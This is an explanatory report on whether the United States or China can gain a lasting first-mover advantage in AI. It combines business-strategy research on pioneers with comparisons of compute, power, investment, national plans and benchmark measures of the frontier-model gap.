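# First-mover advantage in AI: what the United States and China stand to gain

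## What a first-mover advantage is and how to test for one

A first-mover advantage is a gain from acting early that an equally able latecomer does not get. The idea comes from research on business strategy, where the first mover is a company that enters a new market before its rivals. Governments have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). US and Chinese officials have both made an early position in AI a goal of national policy because they believe it will bring wealth, power and a say in the rules.

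The term "first-mover advantage" tends to blur being first, having a lead and having an advantage. Being first means only doing something before others do. A lead means being ahead of a rival at a given moment on a stated measure, such as a test score or the number of advanced chips in use, whether or not it brings any benefit. An advantage is a gain that lasts after a follower arrives. The follower is the country or firm that comes later and can copy, buy or improve on what the leader did.

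Remington-Rand was the first company to sell a mainframe computer and briefly led the market, but it did not keep its lead. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, report that it sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM sold its first machine in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

It also matters what an actor is first in. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, distinguish between being first to develop a technology, to sell a product, and to build up a market, and expect different results from each. The same goes for countries. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five separate AI races between the United States and China. For instance, American companies have the edge in the most capable models, while China leads the world in installing industrial robots.

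### Where an early mover's gain comes from

Most later work starts from *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), which reviewed existing studies and looked for mechanisms that could leave an early entrant better off. One is learning. A company that starts early has more experience than later entrants, and where costs fall with experience, it can undercut them or earn more at the same price. Patents and secrecy help it keep rivals from using what it has learned. Samsung built its position in memory chips this way. It entered successive generations first, earned high profits while it faced little price competition, and spent them on entering the next one early.

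An early entrant can also take scarce inputs, such as raw materials or good locations, before anyone else wants them, and can make it harder for its customers to switch. A customer who has trained staff on one product, or bought software that works only with it, faces a switching cost, which is the money, time or data lost by changing supplier. A late entrant has to offer enough to cover that loss. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

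These mechanisms differ in strength. According to Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010), capturing scarce inputs early is appealing in theory but seldom gives a large advantage in practice. That judgement is about ordinary markets, and inputs that only a handful of firms in the world can make, such as advanced AI chips, may be an exception.

Arriving late also has advantages. A follower can free-ride on the pioneer's research and its spending on teaching buyers what the product is for. It can wait until technical doubts are resolved. Sometimes a new technology lets a follower enter the market without relying on the old one, and the incumbent responds slowly because it has capital sunk in existing plant and does not want to undercut its own products. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, pioneered the minicomputer with great success but failed when personal computers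 arrived.

Copying is usually cheaper than inventing. Research by Mansfield, which Lieberman and Montgomery cite, found that duplicating a patented innovation cost about 65 percent of what the pioneer had paid, and that imitators duplicated 60 percent of the innovations within four years. The savings from learning from the pioneer's mistakes are harder to measure. Early entrants typically experiment with several designs, and once buyers have settled on one, a follower can build that design and skip the failures. Competitors have also begun to enter sooner. Across 46 major product innovations, the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86.

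### What became of the pioneers

The same market can reward both early and late entry, so theory alone cannot establish which effect is stronger. For a long time the data seemed to favour pioneers, whose market share averaged about 30 percent in studies based on PIMS, a large database of business units. But PIMS covered only surviving businesses, and a single informant in each one decided whether it was "one of the pioneers". About 52 percent of the businesses classed themselves that way.

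Golder and Tellis reconstructed the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories from 450 articles and 125 books written at the time. They calculated failure rates and market shares for 36 of the categories, from sewing machines to personal computers. They compared the pioneer, the first firm to sell in the category, with the "early leader", the firm with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

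| | Pioneers, historical records | Early leaders, historical records | Self-described pioneers, PIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% | survivors only |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% | about 30% |
| Still market leader | 11% | 53% | almost half |

The firms that called themselves pioneers in the survey look more like early leaders than actual pioneers. Golder and Tellis suspected that people at successful firms come to remember their firm as the first. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in categories that began after the Second World War. Excluding failed firms raises pioneers' average market share from 10 to 19 percent, so survival bias explains roughly half of the gap between the 10 percent figure and the survey's. Pioneers in the post-war categories led for a median of five years.

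Golder and Tellis did not separate the effect of entry order from that of price, advertising or management. They also measured market share rather than profit, so a pioneer that eventually failed may still have made good money first. Their categories are disputed too. They count Xerox as a follower because 3M was selling copying machines nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery object that the relevant market is plain-paper copiers, which Xerox pioneered. Golder and Tellis had defended broad categories by arguing that, with narrow enough ones, every leader becomes the pioneer of something and the theory cannot be disproved. That seems right, and the same problem is a risk in AI, where it is easy to find some measure on which a favoured country came first.

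The results for profit differ from those for market share. Using PIMS data, Boulding and Christen found in 2003 that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. A study of only the first ten years would therefore find an advantage, even if a thirty-year study might find a disadvantage. Lieberman says in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) that being first is better "in some circumstances" but that on balance first movers do not do well.

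When an early mover wins, timing may not be the reason, because strong firms are more likely to go first and would often have done well anyway. *First-Mover Advantages Versus First-Mover Benefits* (Cirik and Makadok, 2023) therefore separates comparing the first mover with its actual follower from comparing it with how it would have fared had it moved later. Suppose the leader earns 100 and the follower 60, and the leader would have earned 90 by moving second. The leader is 40 ahead of its rival, but only 10 of that comes from moving first. The other 30 comes from being the stronger firm, and the words "equally able" in the definition of a first-mover advantage are meant to exclude it.

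### From firms to countries

A theory of firms applies only partly to countries. Copying, learning and switching costs work in much the same way for both. But a country is not a single actor with a single balance sheet. The US government does not own the leading AI companies or decide what they build, and some of those companies would prefer to put large data centres abroad, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser. A company's gain from moving first may therefore go partly to foreigners. A government can also forbid its companies to sell a rival what it needs and press its allies' companies to refuse as well, a power that firms mostly lack. Countries do not go out of business, so the 47 percent failure rate has no simple counterpart. Finally, Golder and Tellis could average over 36 categories, but for AI there are only two leading countries and one history to study.

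Countries also want gains that market share does not measure. An economic gain is extra income, profit or productivity for a country, as when its factories adopt AI early and produce more per worker than foreign competitors. A political gain is extra power over other states, including military power and leverage over what they need. In Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, described European worries that Washington could cut off AI services that European companies had come to depend on. A normative gain is extra influence over the rules, technical standards and values that others adopt. Kahl and Mitre warn that developing countries that build on subsidised Chinese systems may also take on Chinese practices of surveillance and censorship. Economic gains are probably the easiest of the three to measure, while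 leverage may not be visible until a government uses it.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training it on data. Training and running models takes compute, the computing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Many developers sell access to a model but keep its weights private, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A follower without the weights can still try distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chips, data centres, models and applications together form the AI stack.

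Diffusion is the spread of a technology to other countries, firms and uses. Diffusion matters a great deal if AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, changes many industries and needs a long period of adaptation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work people do. Definitions differ, and Edelman thinks one could argue that a form of AGI already exists.

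### How the claim entered AI policy

In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan whose stated aims, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), include "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI". The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) highlighted those words the same month. American fears of losing a race date from that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race idea. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US body chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned that the country was not sufficiently prepared, and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls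 on chipmaking equipment. Many people may already have been receptive to the idea of a first-mover advantage. *Believing in First Mover Advantage* (2007) reports that the belief dominated the mainstream media despite mixed academic evidence, and that it was stronger among American than Chinese respondents.

Much of the current argument depends on unstated assumptions. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, sets out three disagreements. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025.

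The value of a lead depends partly on how far AI will go. AI may reach superintelligence, meaning it far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or it may stay "bounded and jagged", excellent at some tasks and poor at others, with progress slowing at some point. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier companies expect performance to keep rising predictably with more data and compute, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. In that case, even a narrow lead might be decisive. At the extreme, each advance would help the leader make the next, and catching up would become impossible.

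How long a lead lasts also depends on how easily rivals can copy it. They may be able to reproduce a breakthrough quickly through espionage, stolen weights, distillation or clever training on older chips. But even if they can copy the model, they may need years to match the hardware, data and skilled people behind it.

The remaining disagreement is about whether China is funding huge training runs to reach the frontier first, or concentrating on putting AI to use and waiting to imitate American advances. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings who calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", leans towards the second view.

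Sullivan and Feldman's three questions have two possible answers each, which makes eight possible worlds, and they suggest testing every policy against all eight. The ease of copying bears most directly on first-mover advantage, because the first mover has little time to benefit from a gain that rivals can reproduce in months. But Sullivan and Feldman point out that if progress compounds, arriving first could matter more even where copying is easy. The answers can also change. American export controls make catching up harder, and if China were not racing, it would probably start as soon as the United States reached superintelligence.

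### Four questions for any case

Anyone who claims that a country has gained, or will gain, by moving first in AI has four questions to answer.

1. **Who moved first, and in what?** "America leads in AI" is too broad to test. The mover may be a company and not a government, and being first to build a model is different from being first to sell it widely or to put it to work in factories.

2. **What was gained that a follower did not get?** A higher test score is a lead. Revenue, leverage over a rival or a standard that others have to follow would be a gain. If the follower ends up with the same thing for 65 percent of the cost, the pioneer has partly paid for its competitor.

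3. **How long did it last?** The answer needs a start date and, where the gain has ended, an end date. For a forecast it needs a date by which the gain should be visible.

4. **What would have happened without the early move?** The comparison is between the country as it is and the same country arriving later. Nobody can observe the second, so the evidence has to be indirect: a mechanism that researchers can trace, a similar country that moved later, or a change in the gain when a rival caught up. The United States, with its deep capital markets and large technology companies, would probably have done well in AI even from a later start, and that part of its success is not a first-mover advantage.

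## Why the United States and China are the likely first movers

A developer pays to train a frontier AI model before earning anything from it, and the training cost is the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the model. A company that can raise large sums and sell to a large home market is therefore better placed to take the risk. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Running the model is a further expense. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of the two countries, notes that serving millions of users over a model's lifetime can take more compute than training it. A country might therefore be able to train a frontier model but lack the chips to offer it widely.

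Some inputs are scarce, so money alone is not enough. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Power stations, grid connections and experienced researchers all take years to add.

AI also brings benefits only where businesses and public services use it, so a large economy with a plan for adoption has more reason to invest early. This argument is weaker than the others. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes adoption as fairly independent of development, and the United States ranks only 24th in the share of people using generative AI, behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A country's ability to use AI is a good reason to expect it to benefit, but a poor guide to whether it will build the most advanced models.

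The record so far fits the prediction. Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable systems and found that the United States and China account for nearly all training compute at the frontier. The database doesn't include every model, but a third country training models on that scale would be hard to miss.

### Resources compared

The United States has far more private capital and advanced chips than China, while China has more electricity and, by one count, more of the top researchers. The compute estimate below comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production records to trace where AI chips end up.

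| | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute installed since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Installed data-centre capacity | 53.7 GW | 31.9 GW | JPMorganChase |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | Stanford HAI |
| Firms' capital spending on AI, 2025 | $490bn | $98bn | JPMorganChase |
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 4,670 TWh | 10,707 TWh | JPMorganChase |
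| Average electricity price, late 2025 | $0.18 per kWh | $0.08 per kWh | JPMorganChase |
| Top AI researchers, by country of employer | 32% | 37% | Council on Foreign Relations |

The widest physical gap between the United States and China is in compute, though the Chinese figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. That estimate leaves out chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI separately estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, were smuggled through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats its count of Chinese systems as a lower bound,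 because it includes only those that researchers have verified. But even if China's share were 20 percent, the United States would have more than three times as much.

Private companies own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025.

The gap between the two countries is narrower in data centres, at least by some measures. The United States hosts 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but data centres vary enormously in size, and American ones can draw only 1.7 times as much power as Chinese ones. That ratio probably understates the American lead in computing capacity, since a data centre can have power and cooling but few advanced chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.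 JPMorganChase cites estimates from early 2025 that as many as 80 percent of China's data centres may be idle.

China has the advantage in electricity. Since 2019 it has added more than 2,500 terawatt-hours of annual generation, against 221 in the United States, and BloombergNEF expects it to add nearly six times as much generating capacity as the United States by 2030. American projects face permitting backlogs, slow grid connections and local opposition. In a 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. The difference in average national electricity prices matters less than it appears to, because companies can choose where to build. Power in Dallas costs $0.06–$0.08 per kilowatt-hour, about the same as in China's main data-centre regions.

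AI requires both chips and power, and plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. For now, a shortage of chips seems to hold China back more than a shortage of power holds back the United States. That could change if American construction stalls or China learns to make advanced chips in volume.

How the two countries compare on talent depends heavily on the measure. Chinese organisations employ 37 percent of top researchers, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that China received nearly 70 percent of AI patents granted in 2024–25, though a count of patents shows little about their importance. If the trend of the past ten years continued, top researchers based in China would outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028. That is a simple extrapolation, and researchers can move. The founders of Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, relocated to Singapore,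 partly to reach the global market, and then sold the company to Meta. Beijing barred them from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the sale.

### Why private investment understates Chinese spending

AI companies in the United States raised 23 times as much private investment as those in China, according to data from the firm Quid. Stanford HAI explains that the figures cover private financing, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. They don't measure how much each country spent on AI, so the gap may not reflect the two countries' relative commitment to it.

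The biggest omission on the Chinese side is state money. Chinese authorities set up "guidance funds", which invest in companies to earn a return and to serve the government's priorities. By one estimate, these funds put $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI firms, or about $8 billion a year if spread evenly. Adding that $8 billion to China's private total for 2025 would cut the American advantage from 23 to one to about 14 to one.

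The Chinese state's share of AI investment is larger over a longer period. Since 2013, American AI companies have attracted $757 billion in private investment and Chinese ones $132 billion, a ratio of almost six to one. The ratio falls to about 2.5 to one when the guidance funds are added to China's total and Stanford HAI's estimate of $20.4 billion in US public contracts and grants is added to America's. This second ratio is rough because the periods do not match and the private and state figures for China may overlap.

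Private financing figures also exclude what established companies spend out of their own profits, such as when an internet company pays for its own data centre. Capital spending includes such projects, and by that measure the United States leads five to one.

Private investment figures leave out much of what China is doing in AI. Europe attracted $20.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025, well above China's $12.4 billion, yet China has nearly three times the data-centre capacity of the European Union and trains far more of the leading models. After any reasonable correction, China still invests less than the United States. But the American advantage depends more on investor confidence. AI spending exceeds AI revenue in both countries, and private investors can stop paying sooner than a state that has made AI a national priority.

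### What each government plans and expects to gain

China's 2017 national AI plan listed first-mover advantage as an aim. Under the plan, China was to catch up with the leading AI countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Beijing has since put more weight on using the technology. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy with the help of open-source models. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan* summarises the targets as more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications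 by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. China aims to complete its transformation into an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because 70 percent of people, of firms and of new devices would be three very different achievements. A phone with an AI assistant that nobody opens might count towards the device figure. Beijing is clearer about what it hopes to gain. In the document, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy*, it promises "a revolutionary leap in productivity" and a new kind of economy in which people and machines work together.

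China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since today's AI models became popular and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. The plan gives priority to self-reliance in semiconductors and computing power, and to "embodied" AI (AI in robots and other machines). Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) reports that the plan aims for the digital economy to reach 12.5 percent of GDP, up from a target of 10 percent in the previous plan. Beijing also wants higher productivity to offset a shrinking workforce. According to Janes, another priority is moving the armed forces towards "intelligentised" warfare, which uses AI and autonomous systems.

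Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that the draft outline also called for China to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". This is a much looser commitment than 90 percent adoption by a given year. The contrast gives some support to Kyle Chan's view that Beijing believes in AI without betting on AGI, though a government racing towards AGI might have good reason not to publish a target.

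The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 focuses on frontier AI, and its priorities are faster innovation, more energy and infrastructure, and secure supply chains. The government leaves most of the spending to companies and tries to remove obstacles for them, for example by speeding up permits for data centres. In the largest private project, Stargate, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029.

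According to the Action Plan, as quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad ...". This claim is about size, and a country could have the largest ecosystem without having had the first. It supports a first-mover advantage only if early users attract later ones and then find it hard to leave.

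The Chinese expectation has a similar gap, because a country that adopted AI ten years after China might enjoy the same leap in productivity, perhaps with cheaper and better tools. JPMorganChase describes the two strategies as different bets, the American one on capability at the frontier and the Chinese one on adoption at scale. If both bets succeed, each country will be the first mover in the area it bet on.

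### A study of what puts a country at the frontier

*Pathways to Technological Hegemony* (2026), by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, tries to identify which conditions matter. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, it uses qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each country as a set of conditions that are either present or absent. A condition is necessary if every country with the outcome has it, and sufficient if every country that has it also has the outcome.

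To explain how the United States and China reached the technological frontier, the researchers scored each country yes or no on five conditions: regulatory policy, government investment, private-sector dynamism, military integration and dependence on foreign semiconductors. They concluded that government investment and military integration were "the most decisive factors" and that the other three were neither necessary nor decisive on their own. For instance, they scored the United States as dependent on foreign semiconductors, because American companies rely on TSMC and Samsung, and China as less dependent, because it has invested heavily in its own producers. Since both countries lead in AI, dependence on foreign chips could not be what separates leaders from the rest.

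Two cases cannot support the main conclusion. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and the study covers two. Both countries reached the frontier, so anything they share, including a large population or a nuclear arsenal, will pass the test for a necessary condition. To test whether state spending and military integration are sufficient, the study would have needed to include countries that had both and still did not reach the frontier.

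The result also depends on debatable scores. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which seems inconsistent with scoring China as the less dependent of the two. If both countries had been scored as dependent, the same logic would have made reliance on foreign chips a necessary condition for leading in AI. The American score for government investment is also open to question. The $20.4 billion in public contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024 is about 7 percent of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone, although that total may miss other kinds of public support.

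Comparing two countries can still show that a policy is unnecessary. If the United States and China regulate AI differently, neither approach is necessary for reaching the frontier. A stronger test needs more countries, including some that failed to reach it. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest adding the European Union, Japan and India. *Running for artificial intelligence policy in G20 Countries*, an earlier study by Filgueiras, applied the same method to the policies of G20 members, but the outcome it measured was AI patents, which are a poor proxy for frontier models.

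### Countries that hold what both sides need

Several smaller economies control inputs that neither the United States nor China can easily replace. Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, and its company TSMC earns 70 percent of the world's revenue from making chips that other firms design, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and J.P. Morgan's analysts expect no Chinese maker to threaten it for at least a decade. South Korea is a leader in memory chips, and Japan in wafers and chipmaking chemicals. Control of such inputs is not enough to make a country a first mover, since by that standard Taiwan would have a better claim than China.

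But each of these economies controls only part of a long chain. TSMC makes chips designed by Nvidia and others, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands and materials from Japan. ASML needs components from Germany. None of these economies comes close to the United States or China in the other things a frontier developer needs, such as investment and data centres. Private investors put $1.8 billion into South Korean AI companies in 2025 and $1.1 billion into Japanese ones, and the two countries together have about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity. Taiwan moved early in making chips and the Netherlands in making chipmaking machines, and both profit from that whoever leads in AI models.

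Their control of these inputs also gives them political leverage, but a supplier that cuts off a customer loses income and may push that customer to develop a substitute. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have used their leverage mainly by joining US export controls on China. Taiwan's importance both endangers and protects it, since a conflict over the island would disrupt industries that use chips directly and are worth almost $6 trillion.

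The Gulf states have money, energy and sites for data centres, but for now they are helping an American first mover more than they are becoming one. Their investors have generally favoured American firms, and OpenAI is a partner in a very large data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. The whole Middle East has only 1.1 gigawatts of installed data-centre capacity, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

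Dependence on suppliers makes it less likely that either the United States or China can act alone. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States cannot match China's scale of production and protected home market without a coalition of allies. American chip companies also depend on China for critical minerals, and Beijing showed in 2025 that it was willing to restrict those exports. A country could lead in AI development and still lose much of the benefit if a supplier withheld a key input.

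Some governments want to escape this dependence through "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems they control themselves. Bego (2026), for the think tank Chatham House, lists that effort among the trends that could produce a race with more than two serious contestants. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, considers full self-sufficiency impossible for nearly all states, which can only choose whom to depend on and on what terms. Spending so far supports oiip's view. European governments committed about $3.7 billion to AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, less than American companies spent on AI every three days, on average, in 2025. Europe as a whole has the private capital and industrial base to be a third contender, but it would have to spend far more and concentrate the money on a few large projects.

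## The lead in frontier models

American companies have led in frontier models since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months.

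OpenAI, the pioneering company, has lost the lead several times, but only to other American companies. In Epoch AI's data, 13 models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026: ten from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic.

### From ChatGPT to Kimi K3

Chinese developers started far behind. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126 on the index, while Baichuan1-7B, a Chinese model from June 2023, scores 90. No Chinese model overtook GPT-4 until May 2024, a 14-month lag that is the longest in Epoch AI's comparison.

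In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced models of this kind only four months earlier. R1 scores 140, three points below OpenAI's best model at the time. The surprise wiped $1 trillion off US technology shares, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

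American companies' lead then grew from three points to more than eight by December 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI reached the same conclusion about DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

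Two releases in the summer of 2026 revived the idea that China had caught up. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks on its own, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It scores 152 on the ECI, ten points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out a week earlier.

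Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the leading American models in July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, since it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). K3 ranked third in the world for overall capability, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Its ECI score is 157, five points below Claude Fable 5's.

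By autumn, reports disagreed on whether Chinese models were catching up with American ones. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, still-maturing domestic chip systems and a crackdown on distillation.

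### What each measure counts

The size of the gap depends on the measure, even for a single model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on one index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on another.

| Measure | What it counts | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since 2023 | Many benchmarks, adjusted for difficulty | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
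| CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Mainly agent tasks and short coding problems | 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Arena, March 2026 | People's votes between two answers | 2.7% | China Daily |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, autumn 2026 | Shortfall in performance | About 3% | China Daily |
| Forecast, November 2026 | How far China may fall behind | Up to 9 months | Ahmed |

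The ECI uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare people who sat different tests. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Epoch AI finds the capability values that best fit all the scores at once. To convert the lead from points to time, it takes the best Chinese model on each day and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better. It treats a difference of up to one point as a tie.

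CAISI also combines benchmarks into one scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. According to Digital Today, it estimated the eight-month lag by finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. Epoch AI also scored the two models almost equally, at 149 for V4 Pro and 150 for GPT-5. The agreement between these separate evaluations is good evidence that the lag was real.

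Arena shows people two answers from unnamed models, asks which they prefer and turns the votes into ratings. Rogelberg (2026) described the shrinking Arena gap as a sign that China had nearly caught up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) puts the best American model's lead at 9.3 percent in January 2024 and 1.7 percent in February 2025, so the 2.7 percent lead in March 2026 was a slight widening. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7 percent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. That comparison probably mixes exam scores with votes, because Abiri gives 17.5 points as the gap on one general-knowledge test in 2023.

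Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of Bloomberg, reports the fastest change. The gap it measures between American and Chinese models averaged 10 to 15 percent in the year before June 2026, but was 9 percent in May, 6 percent in June and about 3 percent after DeepSeek's September release. Its analysts point to LiveBench, a ranking of language models in which Chinese models took two places in June.

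### Why the measures disagree

A percentage gap in ratings is hard to interpret, because models that people prefer almost equally can be months apart in capability. If the leader's Arena rating is 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and on a chess-style scale people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller and cheaper GPT-5 mini about as often, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and the two are four points apart on the ECI. The frontier has recently been advancing four points every three to four months.

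The measured lead also depends on the choice of tasks. Chinese models do well on agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Scaling01 considers the index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability. Kimi K3 leads at designing web pages, but in early results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. British and American government evaluators jointly found that K3 was far behind leading American models at offensive hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That finding is less certain than the others because CAISI, the American evaluator, based its cyber score for K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

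Developers also know which public tests will appear in the headlines and can train for them. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. None of the 35 tested cyber skills or work with very long documents. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than their public scores suggest. The blogger gleech says the same may be true of Chinese models, citing one that did worse on new questions. CAISI used two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on, which may partly explain why its estimate of the lead is among the longer ones.

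The measured Chinese lag depends heavily on the date. On the scores Epoch AI had in September 2026, the lag was about seven months on 15 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September it was back to almost six months, because no Chinese developer had released anything better. Most articles about the gap appear just after a Chinese release, when it is small.

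All these measures cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back stronger models when K3 appeared, partly because they worried about misuse. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have less compute, so they probably have less to hold back.

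### How eight points became four months

In Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, the lag depends heavily on how it is counted. The comparison is relevant to the United States and China because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points between January and May 2026 and reported a lag of four months. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a rise of eight points takes 6.9 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

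Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Every ECI score is uncertain, so Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the scores. If an open model beat an older frontier model in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up. An open model can pass this test even if its best estimate is a few points lower. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher best estimate, the lag rose from four months to six.

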